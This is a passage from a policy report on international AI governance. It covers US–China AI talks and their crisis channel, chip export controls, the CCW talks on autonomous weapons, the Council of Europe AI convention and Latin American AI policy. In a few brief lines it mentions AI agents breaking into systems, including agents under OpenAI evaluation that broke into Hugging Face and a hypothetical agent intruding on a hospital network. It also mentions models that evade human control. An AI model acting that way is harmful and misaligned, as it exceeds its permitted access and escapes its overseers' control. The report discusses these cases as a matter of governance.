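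This depends on the company noticing the problem and reporting it. Washington may also hesitate to send technical details, because they could reveal what American systems can do. Beijing has to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. It would help if the message included details that the bank could check against its own records, and if the intrusion stopped when Washington said it would. Officials may still take hours to agree on a message while the software keeps spreading.

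Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The September announcement on AI contains no rules of conduct comparable to those in the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. Officers from both navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong.

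A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer. In 2017 the top American and Chinese generals signed an agreement on crisis communication (Garamone, *U.S., Chinese Military Leaders Sign Agreement to Increase Communication*). China cut off several military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. High-level military contacts resumed only after the California summit. In September 2026 the two militaries promised to conclude a new memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests that the earlier arrangements had not been enough.

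### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they joined Putin in a declaration on nuclear war. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions or the incident channel.

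The claim of an agreement on military AI comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

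| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They exchanged views on AI's risks | United States: concern about Chinese misuse. China: objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No important difference |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | United States: both will say "super intelligence" |
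| Shenzhen, November 2026 | They discussed AI | United States: humans involved in military decisions. China: Xi's call for human control of AI |

Bessent gave two versions of the Shenzhen agreement that differ in scope. The first covers "any" military decision, but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first rule but not the second, because a person had launched the operation. A person can also be "involved" without being in control, for example by approving a list of 200 targets in a few minutes.

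China may understand the idea differently again. According to Breaking Defense, it tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can oversee it or shut it off after release. Few weapons that any army wants would fit that definition, so both governments could endorse human involvement without changing what they build. Even with an agreed definition, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but they cannot see from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval, and its owner can change the software after they leave.

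The exchange Bessent described probably took place in some form, since it resembles what Xi said in public. But until China confirms it or the two governments publish a text, it is weaker than the Lima understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The contest over chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The most advanced chip that China can now buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

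Chinese companies could also use better chips without importing them, by renting time over the internet on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). It took effect on the day of the meeting.

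The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente between the two countries.

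Bessent sees no conflict between the rivalry and the military understanding. He may be right in the case of a narrow promise about military decisions, since neither country has to give up computing power to keep it. He also argued that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

A limit on the most capable systems would be much harder to agree on. The United States has far more computing power than China, so a freeze at current levels would lock in China's disadvantage. American officials would worry that China might use an unverified freeze to catch up. As long as the United States is trying to slow Chinese AI by other means, Beijing has reason to suspect that an American safety proposal has the same purpose.

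### China's case for rules centred on the UN

Xi presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, supports UN discussions on creating an international body to govern it, and opposes exclusive groups and "technological monopolies". In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, with US support, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. China has since backed both the UN AI panel and Russia's contested draft.

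In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China suggested putting its headquarters there. The organization would promote joint innovation, help close the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules. The proposal left membership and voting to later talks with interested governments.

Many developing countries have good reason to like China's proposals, which offer them help with the technology as well as a vote. The case for equal representation is also sound, because most countries had no part in the earlier initiatives led by rich states. But the proposals serve China's interests too. Its opposition to technological monopolies is in practice opposition to American chip controls, and its help with AI capacity can create customers for Chinese models and equipment.

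China's proposal for a separate organization based in Shanghai is also in some tension with its calling the UN the main channel. China describes the organization as a complement to the UN's work, but that depends largely on whether members could outvote the host, which the 2025 proposal did not settle. These proposals also did not commit China to letting foreign inspectors test its most capable models. Such testing matters more for AI risk than the location of the headquarters.

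### Washington's alternative

The White House's Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, published two months earlier, criticized many such bodies for promoting burdensome regulation or coming under the influence of Chinese companies. It proposed instead to supply allies with complete packages of American chips, models and applications. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

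The United States is still open to some cooperation. Trump offered in 2025 to lead work on an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and he accepted the channel with China a year later. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen talks, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were. Washington seems willing to make specific arrangements that it can control or leave, but not to let an international body decide what American companies may do.

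The administration relies on voluntary promises at home. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

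Outside auditors would improve on the Seoul commitments, under which each company judged itself. The accord could also help people in other countries, because the same companies supply much of the world. But other governments are not parties to it, so they have no say in the standards and no formal way to object if Washington relaxes them.

### What a two-power deal would mean for everyone else

The United States and China could reduce much of the danger from AI by themselves, because they have most of the computing power and build most of the leading models. If they avoid a war over a misread cyberattack, countries outside any agreement between them, such as Chile and Kenya, also benefit.

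Nuclear history partly supports this argument. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which they then opened to other states. The ban reduced radioactive fallout worldwide.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent. In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The drafts would have obliged other states to give up nuclear weapons, but they mentioned disarmament by the nuclear powers only in the preamble. Mexico proposed putting a duty to negotiate on disarmament into the treaty itself, and a version of that became Article VI. Argentina and Brazil still considered the treaty discriminatory and stayed out until the 1990s. Because the two powers needed their signatures, smaller states could improve the text, but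 they could not make its obligations equal. An AI deal between Washington and Beijing might not need other signatories, which would give smaller states less influence over it.

The channel and the Lima understanding create no obligations for other countries, so they can only help, though probably not by much. Other governments should worry more about a deal that restricted who may buy chips or publish model weights but exempted the United States and China. Many states already have to follow rules they had no vote on, because of the rivalry between the two countries rather than any deal. For example, under the November rule, a data centre in Brazil that rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company needs an American licence for its advanced chips.

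The channel also does not help other countries in their own emergencies. If an American or Chinese AI agent broke into a hospital network in Peru, the September announcement would not oblige either government to warn Peru.

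## Binding rules: autonomous weapons and the Council of Europe convention

The understandings between the United States and China are political promises, and either government could drop them without breaking the law. Other governments have tried to write binding rules. Members of a UN weapons convention have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years and are now drafting rules, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 European states, finished a general treaty on AI in about two years, partly by letting each government decide how far the treaty applies to private companies.

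### Thirteen years under the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the weapon's users will probably not know who or what it will strike. A soldier who sends a drone against a particular tank has chosen the target, but if the soldier sends it to search ten square kilometres for anything that looks like a tank, the software selects the target and may mistake a tractor for a tank.

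The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which ICT4Peace's *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons* dates to 1980. It limits weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, and members choose which to join. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armies were using them widely. The convention's 128 members, including China, Russia and the United States, decide by consensus.

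Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first put autonomous weapons on the agenda in 2013. Experts met informally in each of the next three years, and in 2016 members set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch. The group produced 11 guiding principles but no binding rules. In December 2021, 16 states, including Brazil, Chile and Mexico, said the group's latest outcome had "disappointed us deeply" (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021).

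In 2023 members told the group to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group had ten days a year for this and was to report in 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaign for a ban, pointed out in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross wanted a finished treaty by 2026.

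The wider membership did even less between sessions. Its 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will. The president had accepted the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and delegates skipped the general debate.

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The agreed text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. Campaigners complained that it did not deal with weapons designed to strike people directly. They also said the United States, Russia and their allies had spent the week trying to weaken it.

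### The Belén communiqué and the General Assembly votes

Latin American and Caribbean governments called early for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in Belén, where more than 30 states endorsed a communiqué on the need "to promote the urgent negotiation of" a binding instrument (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The region had also acted ahead of the major powers with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons there. But the Belén communiqué is not legally binding and does not keep autonomous weapons out of the region.

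Later that year the campaign moved to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. The Assembly's disarmament committee has approved one on autonomous weapons every year since.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva group's text |

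Russia and Belarus voted against the first two resolutions. India opposed the first and abstained on the second. In the full Assembly's vote in December 2024, Nicaragua was the only Latin American country to abstain, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States supported the first two resolutions but voted against the 2025 resolution, which asked for the text "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

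Support in these votes was broad from the start and has hardly grown. The votes commit governments to little, however, and the number of states willing to negotiate in Geneva did grow. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start on the basis of the expert group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and in November Brazil submitted a paper supporting the idea. The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined, according to the peace organization WILPF. By August, 66 of these states were CCW members (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), just over half of the membership. Under the consensus rule, this majority could not open negotiations.

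### What governments disagree about

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control or that cannot be used lawfully, and to regulate the others. The regulations could limit what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where it may operate and for how long. A ship's defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles could stay in service if it covered a defined zone and the crew could switch it off. The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, such as a small drone that searches a town for men of fighting age.

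The United States prefers non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments could revise such norms more easily than a treaty as the technology changed, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might accept them. But an army could ignore them without breaking the law.

Russia contends that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. Those laws do apply to every weapon. They require a commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack. A commander who does not know what a weapon will attack, or when, can hardly do either. Existing law does not specify how much the commander must know, which leaves a gap for new rules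 to fill.

### The Geneva decision of 21 November

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

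The United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Delegates instead agreed on 21 November to give the expert group two more years. The group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Members will decide only after the drafting is finished.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty (ICRC, 2026). The new mandate is a small advance because the group can now write an instrument rather than only its elements. But the consensus rule still applies, so the United States or Russia could block the text in 2028 or accept it only if it is non-binding.

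### Did the landmine and cluster munition bans work?

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments have done twice before. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the mines, and Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. They adopted the treaty in Oslo in September 1997, at a conference whose rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. It took effect in March 1999, after 40 states ratified it.

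Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of these do not explode until somebody touches them. When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) did not agree to negotiate a ban in 2006, Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, 15 months after the first meeting, 107 states adopted a treaty banning the weapons in Dublin.

China, Russia and the United States joined neither the landmine ban nor the cluster munitions ban. Every Latin American country except Cuba joined the landmine ban. Brazil, which had manufactured cluster munitions, stayed out of the cluster munitions ban and objected to negotiating it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. So although Brazil now supports a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, it might not join other governments in a separate treaty.

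Both bans greatly reduced their members' stockpiles. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed all of the nearly 1.5 million weapons they declared, and Peru was the last to finish, in December 2023.

The effect on countries that did not join is harder to judge. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, but that restraint began before the treaty banning them existed. Stronger evidence is that Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate as well as falling orders.

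Casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell and then rose again. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine explain much of the increase. Many of the mines in these wars belonged to armed groups or to governments outside the Mine Ban Treaty.

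The bans have also lost members that feel threatened by Russia. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All but Finland had abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons.

The two treaties therefore succeeded in removing weapons from most of the world's arsenals without the major powers. However, they did little to restrain those powers in war, and they became hard to sustain for countries that faced a heavily armed neighbour outside the treaty.

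A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less effect than the treaty banning mines. Many armies could give up mines without losing much, while the war in Ukraine has made drones more valuable. Governments can also count and destroy mines, whereas a drone's software can be changed after an inspection. A treaty would still bind the states that joined and might discourage their companies from supplying banned weapons.

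The General Assembly offers a third way to adopt a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three. This route could also end a deadlock over autonomous weapons, but it would not oblige the United States or Russia to join.

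### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers civilian uses of AI and opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Drafting began in 2022. The Council's 46 members took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay.

Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They must follow principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and reliability, and identify and reduce risks as a system develops. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. If a welfare office used AI to refuse someone a benefit, for example, that person should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority.

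The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. This choice was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted the convention to cover only the public sector. Each government must publicly declare which option it has chosen, but the convention sets no detailed minimum for the alternative measures.

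There are three further limits:

- Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although these must still comply with international law.
- It does not cover national defence, so it leaves autonomous weapons out entirely.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

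Each party must report on its compliance to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have effective, independent oversight at home. The conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The European Court of Human Rights does not enforce the AI convention, but people in the Council's member states can still go to the court if a government's use of AI violates their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

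### Who has joined, and who can

The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Minimum-participation clauses like this one delay a treaty's obligations until a certain number or group of states has joined. This clause is much easier to satisfy than the original conditions of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which required every state in the region to ratify.

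Nine states and the EU signed the convention on the first day, including Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those that signed in 2025 included Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay, the first Latin American signatory. Signing does not make the obligations binding, and nobody had ratified the convention by its first anniversary in September 2025. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the Trump administration opposes international governance of AI and is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve ratification.

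Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru can sign the convention at any time because they helped to draft it. Brazil, Chile and other countries that did not take part will need an invitation once the convention is in force, and any party can block one. This has not been much of an obstacle with the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and several other Latin American states have joined.

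### What each route gains and loses

| | CCW talks | Separate weapons treaty | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons, possibly with a ban on targeting people | Civilian AI, with a choice of measures for private companies |
| Speed | 13 years, with legal form still undecided | One to two years for the earlier bans | About two years to draft, but no ratifications in the first year |
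| Membership | 128 states, including the major military powers | Willing states only | Mainly European, with some signatories from other regions |
| Enforcement | Not yet agreed | Mostly yearly reports and public pressure in the earlier bans | Reports, national oversight and remedies |

The CCW includes the countries whose weapons matter most, but including them has so far delayed progress. A separate treaty could be faster and stricter, but it would leave those countries out. The Council of Europe got American agreement to a binding text by making its demands on companies flexible, and it may now lose American participation anyway.

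None of these routes covers frontier AI well. Rules on autonomous weapons would apply to a frontier model only if an army built it into a weapon that selects and attacks targets. They would probably not cover a model that recommends targets for an officer to approve, or one that breaks into a power grid.

The Council of Europe convention is broader. Its duty to manage risks could apply to a general-purpose model that helps people make biological weapons or evades human control. But it sets no capability thresholds, does not require specific tests before release and gives no international body access to a developer's systems. The research exclusion is also a serious weakness, because dangerous behaviour can occur before release. OpenAI, for example, was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The convention would cover such testing only if a government successfully argued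 that it interfered with people's rights.

The convention would probably change little for frontier developers in the EU, where the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents. In Uruguay it could do more to strengthen remedies and oversight for the government's use of AI, but regulators there would still have no right to inspect a model in California.

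## What Latin American governments want from AI governance

Latin America, including Uruguay, mostly uses AI that foreign companies build and run. The region's governments broadly agree that they want more computing power, more trained people and systems that work well in their languages. They disagree about how far to regulate companies and what role the UN should have.

### Shared interests

Latin America and the Caribbean receive 1.12 per cent of global AI investment, according to Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), but produce 6 or 7 per cent of the world's economic output. The investment figure comes from an index of 19 countries by CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. CENIA also found that research is concentrated in a few countries, and that more people are learning basic AI skills than advanced ones.

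The shortage of computing power is at least as severe. The United States and China host 90 per cent of the world's large-cluster capacity, and Latin America has only part of the rest. A Colombian hospital that adopts an AI assistant will therefore usually depend on a foreign company for the model and often for the servers too. If the company raises its prices or withdraws the product, the hospital may have no local substitute.

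Language is a shared problem because developers train the leading models mainly on English. Spanish and Portuguese have hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text online, so models handle them fairly well, though they may be less reliable on local law or slang. The gap with English is much wider for the region's hundreds of indigenous languages. Even Quechua and Guaraní, which have millions of speakers, have little digital text for training.

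The International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2024 that generative AI could affect between 26 and 38 per cent of jobs in the region. They thought it could fully automate 2 to 5 per cent of jobs and make workers more productive in 8 to 14 per cent. Many workers in the second group lack the computers or internet access needed to benefit. Workers in the region also label training data and moderate violent or abusive content for AI companies, often without job security or psychological support.

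Minerals and energy give Latin America something to bargain with. According to the US Geological Survey, about half of the world's identified lithium is in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, while Chile and Peru mine about a third of the world's copper. Renewable sources, mainly hydropower, generate roughly 60 per cent of the region's electricity, which appeals to companies that want to build data centres without raising their emissions.

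Copper and lithium give Latin American governments limited leverage over AI companies, because the metals go into many products besides data centres and no government could easily withhold them from AI companies alone. Data centres also use local water and power while employing few people once built. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago because of concerns about water during a long drought, and the company decided to redesign the project with air cooling.

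### Laws at home and partners abroad

| Country | AI law or policy | Ties to the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Government promises investors light regulation | Milei is a close ally of Trump; China is a major trading partner |
| Brazil | Senate passed a detailed bill in December 2024 | Belongs to the BRICS group with China; faces extra US tariffs |
| Chile | Government sent Congress a general bill in 2024 | Free trade agreements with both; China is its largest export market |
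| Colombia | National AI policy adopted in 2025 | The US is its largest export market; joined China's Belt and Road Initiative in 2025 |
| Cuba | National AI strategy adopted in 2024 | Under a US embargo; close to China |
| El Salvador | Law to promote AI passed in 2025 | President Nayib Bukele is close to Trump; relations with Beijing since 2018 |
| Mexico | Numerous bills in Congress | Sends more than four-fifths of its exports to the US; has raised tariffs on Chinese goods |
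| Paraguay | Published an assessment of its readiness for AI | Close to Washington; recognizes Taiwan, not Beijing |
| Uruguay | National AI strategy; signed the Council of Europe convention in 2025 | China is its largest export market |

*Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (Levy Daniel, 2025) found that most AI bills in the region followed the EU's AI Act by sorting AI systems into levels of risk. Under this approach, a system that decides who gets a loan is subject to many more rules than a spam filter.

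The quality of the bills varies widely. Brazil's bill followed three years of discussion. Its safety section includes duties to document and evaluate systems, and the bill also sets out a detailed method for assessing their impact. Peru passed the region's first AI law in 2023, but the law mostly states principles. One Costa Rican bill, written entirely by ChatGPT, would require developers to reduce bias but doesn't specify how. Levy Daniel expected most of the bills to fail.

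Argentina takes the opposite approach to Brazil. Milei's government has presented the lack of regulation as a reason to invest and wants the country to become an "AI hub". In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion. El Salvador, which also courts American firms, announced an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI in December 2025 to bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than a million pupils.

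### Votes on AI at the UN

Paraguay was the only Latin American country to vote against appointing the UN AI panel in February 2026. The others voted in favour or did not take part in the vote. Neither Argentina nor El Salvador joined the United States in opposing the panel, although both governments are close to Trump.

Uruguay spoke in that debate for the Group of 77 (2026), which had asked for a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection of experts. Mexico praised the balance of the list. El Salvador, as co-chair of the UN AI dialogue, welcomed the appointments even though the United States had just described the dialogue as overreach. The co-chair role gave the small country influence over the agenda without committing it to any rule on AI.

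Paraguay also voted against Russia's draft on AI governance in November. It did sign the voluntary New Delhi declaration, as the United States did, so it does not reject all cooperation on AI. Its relations with Taiwan may help explain the two votes, because China supported both the panel and the Russian draft.

Mexico voted for the Russian draft with reservations, Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Cuba very probably voted in favour, judging by its remarks. Published accounts do not record how Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador or Uruguay voted.

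Argentina's other votes show why guessing would be risky. Its delegate told the Assembly's economic committee in 2025 that the UN's central mission is peace and security and that everything else is complementary, according to a United Nations transcript. In the same session, only Argentina and the United States voted against a draft on information technology for sustainable development (United Nations, 2025). This suggests a vote against the Russian text.

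But Argentina did not follow the United States on military AI. According to the United Nations, 167 countries voted in 2025 for a resolution that set up informal talks on the subject in Geneva. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it, while Argentina and Nicaragua abstained. The Argentine and Nicaraguan governments have little in common politically, so they probably had different reasons for abstaining.

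Latin American governments are also divided over voluntary rules for military AI. Spain hosted an international summit on the subject in 2026, and the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries that endorsed the outcome. Chile, Ecuador and Panama are the only Latin American countries on the list. Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica, which hosted the Belén conference, are not on it, although all three want binding rules on autonomous weapons. They may prefer to work on a treaty.

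### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

Governments in the region have found it easier to agree on general declarations. All nine countries in the table above were among the 20 that signed the first, in Santiago in October 2023, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023). The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) records that the ministers discussed setting up a working group that would lead to an intergovernmental AI council for the region.

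Colombia hosted the next meeting, in Cartagena in August 2024. The OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance, the construction of AI ecosystems* (2026) lists 17 signatories, not including Mexico or El Salvador. The signatories agreed to share knowledge about computing capacity, promote AI in Spanish and Portuguese, and coordinate their positions in international forums. Eighteen months later, Paraguay was the only signatory to vote against the UN AI panel.

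In October 2024, ministers met again in Montevideo. The *Montevideo Declaration* (2024) made the working group a space for permanent dialogue and the summit an annual event. The ministers also approved the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024), a plan for 2024 and 2025 to help the region develop common positions on AI ethics.

The next annual summit took place more than 20 months later, in Santo Domingo in June 2026. The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) again established the working group as a permanent body and the summit as an annual meeting. The working group is responsible for monitoring the new roadmap for 2026 and 2027, but it is still much less than the intergovernmental council ministers envisioned in Santiago.

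The new roadmap keeps the same five subjects as the old one: regulation, jobs and skills, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. Governments gave themselves 12 months to carry it out. The planned results include:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI
- a guide to responding quickly when false information spreads
- an open online course on taking gender into account in AI policy
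- a regional standard for data infrastructure
- studies and workshops on infrastructure and on safe environments for experimenting with data

Most of these are documents or training, which a small working group could plausibly finish by mid-2027, but they would do little about the shortage of computing power. A better test, proposed by Gisselle Burbano of UNESCO, the UN agency that supports the summits, is to count the countries that turn their commitments into public policies rather than the number of documents (SciDev.Net, *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 2026).

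Federico Lecumberry, who teaches machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, criticized the Santo Domingo text for leaving out the word "sovereignty", by which he means using knowledge generated by and for the region. The Globethics paper's title includes the word "sovereign". A government can support an online course at little cost, but if it promised technological sovereignty, it would have to decide who pays for the computers and how much to rely on American or Chinese suppliers.

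### What governments have carried out

The clearest completed work is a set of national assessments, which use a standard UNESCO method to examine whether a country's laws, skills and infrastructure are ready for AI. According to the Globethics paper, 14 countries and territories in the region have completed one, including seven of the nine in the table (all but Argentina and El Salvador). The common method lets governments compare their gaps, but completing an assessment does not fix them.

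The most ambitious joint project is Latam-GPT, a language model that CENIA developed with universities and other partners across the region and presented in February 2026. It is meant as a base for developers' own applications. The team started from Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 and trained it further on text from Latin America and the Caribbean, mainly in Spanish and Portuguese. The team plans to add indigenous languages.

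The first version cost about $550,000, mostly paid by CENIA and CAF, the region's development bank. Training a frontier model from scratch costs far more. Extra training can cheaply teach an existing model about Chilean courts or Brazilian history, but it cannot make a model from 2024 as capable as the leading systems of 2026. The team also relied on an American company's base model and Amazon's cloud computing.

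Latam-GPT still has practical value. A ministry can run an open model on its own servers, so it does not have to send citizens' data abroad, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. The project has also given the region's researchers experience in collecting data and training a large model, which they would need to evaluate other people's systems.

Governments have promised far more money for national projects than for regional ones. In November 2025 Mexico announced Coatlicue, a supercomputer that would cost 6 billion pesos, or more than $300 million. That is roughly 600 times the cost of the first version of Latam-GPT. Brazil plans to spend 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, under its AI plan for 2024 to 2028. These figures are planned spending, but they suggest that the larger governments would rather build computing capacity at home than share it.

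### How far severe risk features in official texts

Latin American governments have signed strong warnings about AI, but mostly in texts negotiated outside the region. Brazil and Chile endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and Chile and Mexico signed the Seoul ministers' statement.

The region's own declarations focus on ethics, inclusion and access. Levy Daniel noted that the first roadmap did not address AI safety. The second roadmap deals with disinformation, which can seriously damage an election, but none of the planned results the OECD lists concerns loss of control, weapons or tests for dangerous capabilities.

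Civil society has similar priorities. Thirty organizations and academic institutions from ten countries, along with some international groups, contributed to the Globethics paper ahead of the first UN AI dialogue, and 18 endorsed the final version. The paper says the region focuses mainly on "present, already materialized risks", without neglecting frontier models and AI agents. It calls for bans on lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring and mass biometric surveillance.

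The paper is not a statement by governments, but it had a way to reach them. Its sponsors consulted people in Santo Domingo the day before the ministers met, and the Globethics (2026) agenda listed Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair of the UN AI dialogue, among the speakers.

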